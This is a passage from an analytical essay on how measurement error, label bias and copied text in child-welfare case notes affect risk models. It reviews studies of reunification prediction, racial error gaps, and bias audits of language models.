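Suppose an agency visits 1,000 families in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 200 homes in each group have a real hazard, such as exposed wiring. Workers note 80 per cent of the real hazards in both groups. They also report a hazard in 10 per cent of the safe homes in group A and 20 per cent of those in group B. These rates are made up. Owens's experiment with teachers suggests that such errors can differ by race, but it gives no rates for case notes.

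| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with a real hazard | 200 | 200 |
| Real hazards that workers note | 160 | 160 |
| Safe homes where workers report a hazard | 80 | 160 |
| All homes that the notes flag | 240 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 50% |

On paper, group B has a third more dangerous homes than group A, although the true number is the same.

If a developer pools the groups and gives a model only the flags, the best estimate of the chance that a flagged home has a real hazard is 57 per cent (320 of 560 flags). That is too low for group A and too high for group B. Adding the family's group to the model would fix this, but only if the developer knows which homes really had hazards.

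Often the developer has only the notes, so the flags themselves become the label. Suppose the model predicts them from other information, such as the age of the building and the family's group. If a home's true probability of a hazard is *p*, the probability that a worker flags it is:

Group A: 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

Group B: 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

A model that predicts the flags well will reproduce these probabilities. A group B home with no chance of a hazard will score 0.2, the same as a group A home with a one-in-seven chance. The gap between the groups is 0.1(1 − *p*), so it is widest for the safest homes. The model still ranks homes correctly within each group, and someone who checked only one group would find nothing odd.

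### What the error does to a slope

Many notes describe degrees of risk rather than a yes or no. Let X be a family's true risk, with a variance of 1 and the same average in both groups. Let N be the risk score that someone would give the family after reading the note:

N = X + *d*G + *u*

Here *G* is 1 for families in group B, who make up half the total, and 0 for the rest. The shift *d* is 0.5, so notes about group B overstate risk by half a standard deviation. The term *u* is random error with variance 0.5. Suppose the true outcome, such as a later injury score, rises by 0.6 for each unit of *X*.

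The developer can't see X, so she fits a line that predicts the outcome from N. The slope of that line is the covariance of the outcome and N, divided by the variance of N. Only the X part of N moves with the outcome, so the covariance is 0.6. The variance of N is 1 from true risk, 0.5 from random error and 0.0625 from the group shift (0.5² × 0.25, because a fifty-fifty split has a variance of 0.25):

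slope = 0.6 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.0625) = 0.384

Random error causes most of the weakening, since the slope would be 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 without the group shift. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives the general rule: random error multiplies the slope by the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. The rule is exact for a straight-line model like this one. It is approximate for logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and works best there when the effect or the error is small.

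Although weak, a slope of 0.384 is the best available for predicting outcomes from notes of this quality, because it accounts for the noise in them. Reading it as the effect of risk itself would be a mistake, and so would continuing to use it after workers start writing better notes.

The group shift hardly changes the slope, but it leads to different predictions for equally risky families in different groups. Their notes differ by 0.5 on average, so their predicted outcomes differ on average by 0.5 × 0.384, or about 0.19.

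Measurement error can make effects look larger as well as smaller. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it always makes them look smaller among five myths about measurement error. An effect can look larger when the error is in something the analyst is trying to adjust for. Suppose poverty leads to both messy kitchens and foster care placements, and workers record mess accurately but poverty badly. The adjustment for poverty will be incomplete, and mess will look like a stronger cause of placement than it is.

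### True outcomes and decisions as labels

If the developer has true outcomes as labels, she can remove the group shift by adding G to the model. The best prediction is then:

predicted outcome = 0.4N − 0.2G

The second term subtracts exactly what the shift added, so equally risky families now get the same prediction on average. The random error remains.

Now suppose the label is a supervisor's decision based on the note and, for simplicity, that the supervisor sets the level of response equal to N. The model can then predict the label perfectly from N. Adding G does not change the prediction, because N already accounts for the whole decision, including the part that came from the writer's bias.

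Yet the note explains only 1 / 1.5625, or 64 per cent, of the variance in true risk. Of the variance in N, 32 per cent is random error and 4 per cent is the group shift. Suppose the supervisor opens a case whenever N exceeds 1, and the random error follows a bell curve. A family of exactly average risk then has about an 8 per cent chance of a case in group A and a 24 per cent chance in group B. A developer who looked only at overall fit might easily dismiss the group shift because it makes up so little of the variance.

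If workers wrote down random numbers and supervisors based their decisions only on them, a model could predict every decision even though the notes were worthless.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are cases they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has just memorised quirks of the training cases. But the same workers wrote the notes in the held-out cases, and the same supervisors acted on them, so the label there contains the same error and the model will again get a perfect score.

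Real decisions rarely follow one note so closely. At the agency Moon and colleagues studied, caseworkers used both their notes and their risk assessment scores to justify the outcome they recommended, and that outcome was the label. A worker who misjudged a mother could therefore have put the same error in two features and, through the recommendation, in the label. The judge could also hear other evidence, so the features and the label overlapped only partly.

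### Measuring something nobody can see

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain why a model's good test score can mislead in this way. They use the word "construct" for an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as risk or teacher effectiveness. To measure a construct, someone has to choose things that can be observed, such as arrests or pupils' test scores, and assume how they relate to it. They argue that computer scientists often forget these assumptions and treat the measurement as the construct, and that many unfair results come from the mismatch between the two.

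Their simplest example is height. If a person measures someone many times with an ordinary ruler, the errors are small and centred on zero, so the average approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men are more likely than women to overstate their height, and they overstate it by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove that difference, which is *d* in the formula above.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measurement for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result when nothing has changed. They cite a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But a biased measurement can still be reliable. If every worker overstates the risk in group B by 0.5, the score from a second visit will be too high by the same amount.

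Validity is harder to establish. One test is to compare a measurement with other measurements of the same construct, but these may share its flaws. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a tool for predicting reoffending would probably agree with other tools that also count arrests as crimes, giving a false sense of security. Similarly, an NCFAS score and a note from the same caseworker could agree because both contain that caseworker's errors.

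A better test is to compare the measurement with something relevant that the developers left out of it. Jacobs and Wallach call this predictive validity and distinguish it from predicting held-out data. Their example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, whose developers used future medical costs as a proxy label for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the model's scores with measures of patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had often had less access to care, so less had been spent on them. Testing the model on held-out costs could not have revealed this problem, because those costs were the same faulty proxy for need.

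For exposed wiring, the equivalent would be to send an electrician to a random sample of homes in each group, including homes the notes don't flag.

Jacobs and Wallach also point out that people mean different things by a "fair" score. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its makers replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. A tool like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' true rates differ. The notes in the hazard example fail both standards, although they could have met both because the true rates are equal. Workers wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe homes in one group and 20 per cent in the other, and their flags are right 67 per cent of the time in the first group and 50 per cent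 in the second.

### When more information makes a model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that extra features, which a developer may add to make up for a poor label, can make the problem worse.

Suppose, in the earlier formula, that the developer has an accurate measure of true risk, X, but her label is still the supervisor's decision. A model that uses only X gives equally risky families the same prediction and explains 64 per cent of the variance in decisions. If she adds the family's group, G, the model explains 68 per cent, but it predicts a response 0.5 higher for a family in group B than for an equally risky family in group A. Adding G therefore introduces the writer's bias into the predictions, whereas it removed that bias when the label was the true outcome.

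The general rule in Zanger-Tishler et al. is to compare people who are alike on the model's other features. If, among those people, a further feature is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse, the developer should normally leave it out. The paper's main example is arrests.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but police patrol one person's neighbourhood much more heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and may predict crime worse. Likewise, if two mothers have each been the subject of three hotline calls, the one whose neighbours and teachers call more readily may have done less to prompt the calls.

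Nobody records true offending, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate it, and their crime results depend on what they assumed. Their medical test is more persuasive because it included a measure of patients' later health. Using a synthetic copy of the data from Obermeyer's study, they trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every size of the care programme, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

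The paper also proves an exception, which is that extra information generally helps if the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise unrelated to any of the features. So a developer needs some idea of how the label's errors arise before deciding what to put in the model.

### Feedback from past investigations

A past investigation is partly the result of an old note, and it can become a feature in a new risk score. If each visit to a safe home in group A has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false report of a hazard, and the workers' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false report in the file after five visits is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. In group B, where the chance per visit is 20 per cent, it is 67 per cent after five visits. If a false report raises the family's score, and a higher score brings more visits, the first mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

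Feedback can also hide real danger. Moon and colleagues note that an agency will probably step in once it considers a family high-risk. If that help keeps the child safe, the records will make an accurate warning look like a false alarm.

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased decisions isn't always biased in the same direction. They analyse police searches, where the data reveal whether someone was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them. In their model, officers search Black people on weaker suspicion than white people.

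A made-up hotline can show their reasoning. An agency receives 1,000 calls about each group. In each group, 200 calls sound alarming, but nobody records how a call sounds. Half of the alarming calls and a tenth of the others concern a real danger, which makes 180 real dangers per group. A biased screener sends investigators to only the alarming calls about group A, but to every call about group B. The risk that a model would estimate depends on the label:

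| Label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Danger found, using only investigated families | 100 / 200 = 50% | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| Whether the agency investigated | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% |
| Danger found, counting all other families as safe | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| True rate of danger | 18% | 18% |

With the first label, the screener's bias against group B makes that group look safer than group A, because her weak suspicions about its members rarely prove right. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. With either of the other labels, the model inherits her bias.

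Bias reversal does not necessarily conflict with Jacobs and Wallach's claim that using arrests as a proxy for crime "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". An arrest is itself a police decision, so a model that predicts arrests is closer to the second label than to the first. Bias reversal also requires an accurate record of what the search found. Contraband is fairly easy to verify, but in child welfare, the investigator who visits the home also writes the finding. If she misjudges families in group B, the first label will contain her error too.

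### Copies and first impressions

The hazard example shows how much copying can reduce the reliability of a repeated label. Suppose a second worker visits each flagged home and makes independent mistakes at the same rates. In group B, both workers will flag 128 homes with a real hazard and 32 safe ones, so a double flag is right 80 per cent of the time. If the second worker copies the first instead, all 320 homes get a double flag, and it is right only 50 per cent of the time.

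Clinicians copy a lot of text from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one American health system for ten-word runs that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These made up 50.1 per cent of the text, and 45.9 per cent of the duplicated text came from a different author. Some of the matches may come from shared templates rather than copying. Steinkamp and colleagues didn't measure how much of the copied text was wrong, but they warn that an error can spread until there are too many copies to correct.

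Social workers in that health system wrote shorter notes than doctors or nurses did, and a smaller share of their text was duplicated. Staff at a child-welfare agency may have different habits. Copying particularly matters for a topic model because each pasted paragraph about a mother's drinking increases the share of the file about alcohol, even if nobody has seen her drink since the first note.

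A later writer can also repeat an impression without copying any words. In a randomised experiment at an American teaching hospital, 413 medical students and junior doctors read one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who came to the emergency department in severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts. In one, he "refuses" his oxygen mask and insists that his pain is "still a 10". In the other, he is not tolerating the mask and still has pain of 10 out of 10. The first note also included irrelevant details that made him seem poor or badly behaved.

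Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes to the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors among them also chose less aggressive pain treatment (4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). Many readers could point out the loaded phrases when the researchers asked, so noticing the language evidently didn't stop it from influencing them.

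The experimenters packed many such phrases into one note, so the effect of a typical note is probably smaller. They also didn't ask anyone to write the next note, but the impression could plausibly carry over into it. A patient who gets too little pain relief will probably ask for more, and the next doctor may describe him as demanding. That description could be accurate and still mislead the next reader, as with the mother who answers a curt investigator curtly.

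Drafting notes with software doesn't necessarily keep stigmatising language out of the record. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4 per cent of the drafts and 24.0 per cent of the final versions, so clinicians added such language more often than they removed it. The researchers counted terms from a list, which can't show whether a term was justified in a particular case. Stigmatising language may also affect software that reads clinical notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that it skews the decisions of large language models.

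### Why more data doesn't necessarily help

Even an agency with three million notes can't ignore mistakes in individual ones. Van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that a large sample makes such mistakes harmless as another of their myths. In the slope example, suppose the outcome also has a variance of 1. The developer's estimate of the slope would usually fall between about 0.25 and 0.52 with 100 families, and between 0.383 and 0.385 with a million. The larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of 0.384, but the effect of true risk is still 0.6.

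Random error also makes real patterns harder to detect, and adding more families to the data does help with this. But van Smeden and colleagues say that when measurements are unreliable, a study may need 50 times as many observations, or more, to make up for the lost precision.

Collecting more notes on each family is different, because it can reduce the random error itself. If *k* workers each write a note, and the random errors have variance 0.5 and a correlation of *r* with one another, the error in the average note has this variance:

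0.5 × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

With five independent notes, *r* is 0 and the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If four of the workers copy the first, *r* is 1 and the variance stays at 0.5. If they are only influenced by the first note, so that *r* is 0.5, five notes reduce the variance to 0.3, and adding more notes cannot bring it below 0.25.

An agency may not need repeat notes on everyone. Another article titled *Reflection on modern methods* explains how to measure a sub-sample of people twice and use the results to correct the slope. Within one group in the example, two independent notes on the same family would have a correlation of 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Dividing the weakened slope of 0.4 by 0.67 recovers the true slope of 0.6. The correction works only if the errors are random and the second worker hasn't read the first worker's note.

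None of this removes differential error, and the unfairness can get worse. If 100 workers write independent notes on each family, the group shift stays at 0.5 but the random error almost disappears. The slope on the average note then rises from 0.384 to about 0.56, so the gap in predicted outcome between equally risky families grows from 0.19 to 0.28. To correct the shift, the agency would have to estimate it by checking some of each group's notes against a record that doesn't share the writers' bias.

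## What models trained on case notes have predicted

If case notes contain real information about families, software trained on them should predict at least something about what happens to those families. Moon and colleagues tested this with notes from the Midwestern agency's Family Preservation Services team, comparing how well a family's notes and its risk assessment scores predicted reunification.

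### The reunification experiment

The agency supplied 12,576 notes on 471 families and discharge records for 339 families, and 277 families appeared in both sets. The researchers joined each of these families' notes into one document in date order, then removed names, numbers, punctuation and very common words. The documents averaged 3,299 words, and the longest had 38,748. A topic model then represented each document as a mix of 19 topics in different proportions. One topic was mostly about attempts to reach parents by phone, and another was about who lived in the home and whether it had food, furniture and toys.

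The label "reunified" meant that the case ended with the child returning to the birth parents, as more than 80 per cent of cases did. The only other label, "not reunified", covered adoption, guardianship, independent living and "concurrent" plans, in which workers still try to send the child home while preparing an alternative. Some children with concurrent plans may therefore have gone home later.

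The researchers trained their models on 70 per cent of the families and tested them on the rest. Because so many families were reunified, a model could look accurate by predicting reunification for every family. To discourage this, the researchers balanced the training data with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by blending similar real ones. Each model then learned from 500 reunified and 500 non-reunified cases, most of them artificial.

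Moon and colleagues trained two types of model, random forests and support vector machines. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups. They trained each type on the notes, the parents' AAPI scores, and the caseworkers' NCFAS scores, alone and in every combination. This gave seven sets of inputs and fourteen models. For each set of inputs, the table shows the model that identified the most non-reunified families. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that reproduce the published rates.

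| Information used | Non-reunified families identified | Reunified families misclassified | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting reunification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 | 70.2% | 83.3% |
| AAPI | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| NCFAS | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| AAPI and NCFAS | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| AAPI and notes | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 84.1% | 86.4% |
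| NCFAS and notes | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| All three | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The model trained on case notes identified 35.7 per cent of the families that were not reunified, compared with 16.7 per cent for the best model that used only risk assessments. The researchers conclude that neither source can predict how a case will end, though the notes contain weak signals that the scores lack. They suspect that the scores were too favourable, since most parents want their children back and the team's job is to help them.

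### How much the experiment can show

The rates of 35.7 and 16.7 per cent represent five families identified from the notes and one from the AAPI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 16 to 61 per cent for the notes and about 3 to 56 per cent for the AAPI. If the AAPI model had identified one more family, its rate would have been 33 per cent. The two test sets also contained different numbers of families, because many families had no AAPI scores.

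The notes model labelled 21 of the 84 families as non-reunified and was right about five of them. Picking 21 families at random would find at least five non-reunified families about 24 per cent of the time. This result is therefore hardly any evidence that the topic proportions predict reunification, and even less that they predict it better than the scores do.

Moon and colleagues compare their models with a "constant predictor" that guesses each outcome half the time. It would find half of the non-reunified families, while the notes model found 35.7 per cent. But it would also be wrong about 35 of the 70 reunified families, compared with 16 for the notes model. Always predicting reunification would have been correct for about 83 per cent of families, compared with 70 per cent for the notes model, but it would never have found a family that needed a different plan.

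The experiment could also have missed a real signal. Only 101 families were available to train the AAPI models, and if their outcomes resembled those in the test set, about 14 of them had not reunified. SMOTE can turn 14 families into 500 rows, but it can't add a kind of family that wasn't among the 14. The researchers also entered each risk score as a separate category, which removed the information that a score of 3 is closer to 4 than to 9. Adding scores to the notes made the models worse at finding non-reunified families, which may be another sign that they had too many features for so few cases.

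The topic model discarded most of what the workers had written, including numbers and common words. Without these, "Mother attended all 3 visits" and "Mother attended 0 of 3 visits" are both just notes about a mother attending visits, and they would get nearly the same topic proportions even though a judge would see a large difference between them.

Reunification is also a decision, so a worker may accurately record that a mother has stopped drinking and attends every visit, and the judge may still refuse to send her son home because she has nowhere for him to live. Mistaken notes can also agree with the decision, as in the earlier example of a supervisor who relied on them. The poor results are therefore a reason not to use this model, but they aren't evidence that the notes were false.

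### Adding notes to an existing risk model

Field and colleagues had far more data. They tested whether adding old notes would improve a county's model for scoring hotline calls, which predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The original model could use 818 pieces of structured data about the people in a referral.

For each child, the researchers collected notes that mentioned the child's first name and dated from the year before the referral. They then used a preliminary model to select the 500 words that pointed most strongly towards placement and the 500 that pointed most strongly away from it. The new features recorded how often each word appeared in the child's notes, with more weight for words that few other notes contained. A random forest used these features together with the structured data.

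Researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false alarms. If we pick at random one child who later entered care and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first child a higher score. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

Adding the notes raised the AUC from 75.8 to 76.3 per cent. One reason for the small gain is that only 4,133 of the 14,417 test cases had any notes from the previous year. Among those cases, the AUC rose from 69.8 to 71.9 per cent. A random forest that used only the text had an AUC of about 62 per cent, so the text contained some predictive information, but much less than the structured data.

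The researchers then counted a case as flagged if its score was in the top quarter, the county's threshold for mandatory investigation. The published rates imply that among 1,000 cases with notes, about 196 children later entered care and 804 didn't. The original model flagged about 117 of the 196 and 255 of the 804. With the notes added, it flagged about 138 and 324. Adding the notes led to 21 more flags for children who later entered care and 69 more false alarms.

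Field and colleagues explain that the new model generally treated the existence of notes as a sign of risk, giving children with notes higher scores whether or not they later entered care. That can make sense statistically, because a family with recent notes has recently been involved with the agency. But a family could also score higher because someone had written about them, even if the notes were reassuring, and the researchers warn that this could encourage repeated investigations.

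### What happened to the racial gaps

The next table shows accuracy and errors by race. A false positive is a flagged child who didn't enter care, and a false negative is an unflagged child who did.

| | Black children, no text | Black children, text added | White children, no text | White children, text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: accuracy | 75.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| All cases: false positive rate | 20.8% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 20.0% |
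| All cases: false negative rate | 43.2% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Cases with notes: accuracy | 64.8% | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.4% |
| Cases with notes: false positive rate | 33.4% | 43.6% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Cases with notes: false negative rate | 40.6% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 32.7% |

Across all cases, adding text narrowed the racial gap in false positives from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.4. It also narrowed the gap in how often the model flagged Black and white children, from 3.2 points to 2.7.

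Among children who had notes, however, the gap in false positives more than doubled, from 2.7 points to 6.2. The overall gap still narrowed because the model now flagged more cases with notes and fewer without them. The published rates imply that the improvement came from children whose families had no recent notes, among whom the gap fell from about 2 points to about half a point.

Moon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that adding text "may mitigate racial disparities" in predictions of placement. Field and colleagues do write, in one sentence of the original paper, that text may improve the disparities. But they describe their main result more cautiously, as "no evidence of increased racial bias" in risk assessment, and warn that other models or subsets of the data may give different results. The subset with notes matters most for judging notes, and it gives little support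 to the claim that text reduces disparities. Text helped the model find more of the Black children who later entered care, but it also produced more false alarms about Black children than about white children.

These error rates compare the model's predictions with the agency's decisions. A flagged child whom the agency left at home counts as a false positive, even if the home was dangerous. If this county resembled Michigan, where workers were less likely to place white children than Black children at similarly high risk, some of the white children counted as false positives were correctly flagged.

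### Notes written before and after a decision

In an appendix, Field and colleagues repeated the experiment with notes from the investigation itself instead of notes from earlier contacts. These notes raised the AUC from 75.9 to 80.5 per cent for predicting placement, and from 77.2 to 86.1 per cent for predicting whether the agency would open a case.

The most heavily weighted words suggest why. They included shortened forms of "decision", "services", "hearing" and "crisis" for opening a case, and "foster", "placement" and "hearing" for placement. The researchers conclude that notes often document and justify decisions. If an investigator writes, "Discussed foster placement with supervisor, hearing on Thursday," a model can predict foster care from those words without any information about the family.

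This also makes the result of the reunification experiment more surprising. Moon and colleagues used all of each family's notes, including any written shortly before discharge, when workers may already have known how the case would end. A reader could probably have identified many of the children who weren't going home. Asking an experienced caseworker to try would have shown whether the notes lacked the information or the topic model had lost it.

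The earlier notes are the better test of what notes reveal about families, and they raised AUC by about two points for the children who had them. The gain is small, but the model already used hundreds of other facts about each family, which presumably covered some of the information in the notes.

### Finding names and linking pronouns

Field and colleagues also tested software that extracts information without predicting anything. One such method, named entity recognition, finds the names of people in text. It could save a worker hours of reading when a judge orders a child out of the home and the worker has to find a relative who can take her that night. The grandmother's name may appear only in a note from two years ago.

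The researchers ran four such tools on the county's notes to check whether they found the names of people listed in the county's records. All four missed Black clients' names more often than white clients' names. For first names in open cases, one widely used tool found 61.5 per cent of Black clients' names and 72.8 per cent of white clients' names, while the best tool found 96.2 and 98.0 per cent.

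The tool missed 3.8 per cent of Black clients' names and 2.0 per cent of white clients' names, so it was nearly twice as likely to miss a Black client's name. The test included about 6.7 million pairings of a note with a Black client's first name. If the tool had done as well on those as on white clients' names, it would have found roughly 117,000 more. It tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Ruby". If it missed a grandmother's name, a child could be placed with strangers even though her grandmother was willing to take her.

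The note may be accurate in these cases. The worker spelled the grandmother's name correctly, but the software didn't recognise it as a name. Even if an agency trained its staff to write notes without errors, it could still lose more information about Black families than about other families.

The other test covered coreference resolution, the task of working out that "Ms. Jones", "MGM" (maternal grandmother) and "she" are the same person. A note about drug use is of little help if the software attributes the drugs to the wrong relative. The researchers had only 200 notes in which people had marked the correct links, and they found no statistically significant racial differences. A system trained on medical notes scored about two points higher on notes about Black families. When the same system was trained on child-welfare notes instead, it scored about one point higher on notes about white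 families.

The latter system also found a slightly larger share of the problems in notes about Black families than in notes about white families, and the reverse was true for treatments. A summary based on its output could make Black families look more troubled and white families better supported. But the test notes contained only 42 treatments for Black families and 29 for white families, so more data are needed to tell whether these differences are real.

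### Tests with language models

Both child-welfare experiments used fairly old methods that count words or topics, which loses word order and most of the context. Field and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, a neural language model, but it did worse than the random forest, possibly because it could process only the last 512 word-pieces of a child's notes. Models that can process much longer texts might do better.

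Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, studied 982 women and 1,649 men in a Midwestern state's locked treatment facilities, which have lower security than prisons. As part of their therapy, residents sent each other short written "affirmations" of good behaviour and "corrections" of bad behaviour. The researchers had more than 200,000 of these messages and knew who had returned to prison within three years (about a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women).

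The study used BERT, an early language model, to turn each message into 768 numbers that reflect its words in context, then averaged these numbers for each resident. The AUC for predicting a return to prison was barely above 50 per cent with only information available before residents arrived. Adding the text and adjusting BERT to the task raised the AUC to between 70 and 72 per cent.

The gain was so large partly because the starting point was so weak. The background data included the total score from a standard 54-question risk survey but not the answers to individual questions. The county model that Field and colleagues started from already had an AUC of almost 76 per cent, so text could add less.

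Residents wrote these messages to their peers, whereas staff write case notes, so the messages a person sent are a sample of their own behaviour. But Nath and colleagues also made predictions from the messages each person had received, which are closer to case notes because they contain other people's opinions of that person. These improved the predictions at least as much as the messages people had sent.

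This is a problem for the argument that text can't predict much because it records the writer's perception. Each correction records one resident's view of another, and some were presumably unfair. But the women's messages averaged about 125 per resident and the men's about 50, and they came from different people, so many individual misjudgments would have cancelled out. A family's file, by contrast, may come from three or four workers who have read each other's notes. The peers also presumably had no say in who went back to prison, so their messages and the outcome were less likely to share mistakes than a caseworker's notes and recommendation.

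### Bias in ambiguous cases

Large language models can also judge a text without training on an agency's records. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented emergency calls. Each model read a transcript and assigned one of five priorities, from no police response to an immediate specialist response.

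The researchers wrote fifteen pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. The calls in each pair described the same incident but differed in one detail about a person. One version might mention that a suspect was a Black man or wore Islamic dress, while the other gave no description. In the gender pairs, one version involved a woman and the other a man. The researchers gave each model every version thirty times, with slightly different opening and closing phrases, and collected 19,800 answers.

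In six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the extra detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which described ambiguous situations such as loitering, an abandoned bag or a person being followed home, the average change was 0.207 levels. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from these nine pairs.

The changes didn't always follow stereotypes. Mentioning Islamic dress raised the urgency assigned to an abandoned bag at a subway station, but lowered it for a man loitering near a monument. When an English-speaking caller said that the man following them home was Black, the average priority fell by 0.22 levels, which could mean a longer wait for help. Guey and colleagues suggest that training meant to suppress racial bias may have overcorrected, but they couldn't test this.

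The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls may be a little exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have grouped the calls after seeing which produced bias. They also can't tell which priority was correct for an ambiguous call. But the pattern is plausible, since race has little room to influence a model when the facts settle a call's priority. Human judgments show a similar pattern. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which classification was 93 per cent accurate for incidents in progress and 83 per cent for others.

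Their result also fits the earlier test, in which changing the race and sex in Boston police narratives made little difference to models' answers. Much of that test was about fairly concrete facts, such as whether someone was homeless. If the same pattern holds for case notes, a model should treat "tested positive for heroin" the same way for every mother, but may treat "seemed uninterested in her son" differently depending on what else is written about her. Neither experiment used child-welfare notes or tested for bias in the writing.

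### Would better records predict better?

A competing explanation for the weak results in child welfare is that people's lives are hard to predict from any records. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence for this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, including extra families with unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visited some of the homes.

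From more than 15,000 features collected between birth and age nine, the researchers tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from 2,121 families. They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it did worse. The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model scored zero or below. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other.

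The elaborate models also predicted only slightly better than a simple method. For each outcome, the researchers fitted an ordinary regression on the single feature most closely associated with it. The elaborate models improved R² by a median of 0.01.

These results make it harder to blame case notes for the failure to predict reunification. The survey had trained interviewers, standard questions and years of data on each child, and models trained on it still did badly. But Cantrell and colleagues were predicting six years ahead, while many agency models predict only weeks or months ahead. Longer-range predictions are usually less accurate because unexpected events, such as a parent losing a job, have more time to happen. The reunification models used scores collected at discharge to predict the outcome of the same case, so small samples and crude features are a much better explanation for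 their failure than general unpredictability.

Foster care placement also seems more predictable than most outcomes in the survey. About 14 per cent of the children in Field and colleagues' test entered care. At that rate, if the model's scores followed bell curves, its AUC of 76 per cent would correspond to an R² of very roughly 0.1. This is about three times the survey's median, but it leaves around 90 per cent of the variation unexplained.

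The survey also provides weak evidence that impressions are harder to predict. Outcomes that interviewers reported, such as whether a teenager appeared anxious or a home was dark inside, had a median R² of −0.03, compared with 0.09 for outcomes that the main caregiver reported. Interviewers visited only some of the homes, and the smaller samples may explain the difference. But outcomes that combined several questions were more predictable than single answers, as we would expect if combining answers partly cancels out random errors.

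The unpredictability of an outcome and the writer's error can both limit a model's accuracy. Suppose a family's true risk explains 10 per cent of the variation in an outcome, and notes capture 64 per cent of the variation in true risk, as in the earlier example. The best straight-line prediction from the notes would then explain 6.4 per cent of the variation in the outcome. Correcting every error in the notes would raise this to 10 per cent. The model would improve substantially, but the agency would still know very little about what will happen to any particular child.

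## Which uses of case notes withstand the writer's error

Case notes that predict little may still be useful for other purposes. If a researcher wants to know how caseworkers describe mothers, the word "hostile" is useful whether or not the mother was hostile. If a worker needs a grandmother's phone number, only that entry has to be right, and he can check it by dialling. A manager who follows a family's progress needs notes that change when the family does. Risk scoring requires the most of notes, because nobody can check the resulting judgment about a family until much later, if ever.

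Someone who thinks notes record the writer's perception would probably accept only the researcher's use. Someone who thinks they record facts would also accept the use involving the grandmother, and perhaps the score. Someone who treats notes as an imperfect instrument would want to test each use separately.

### Studying the agency

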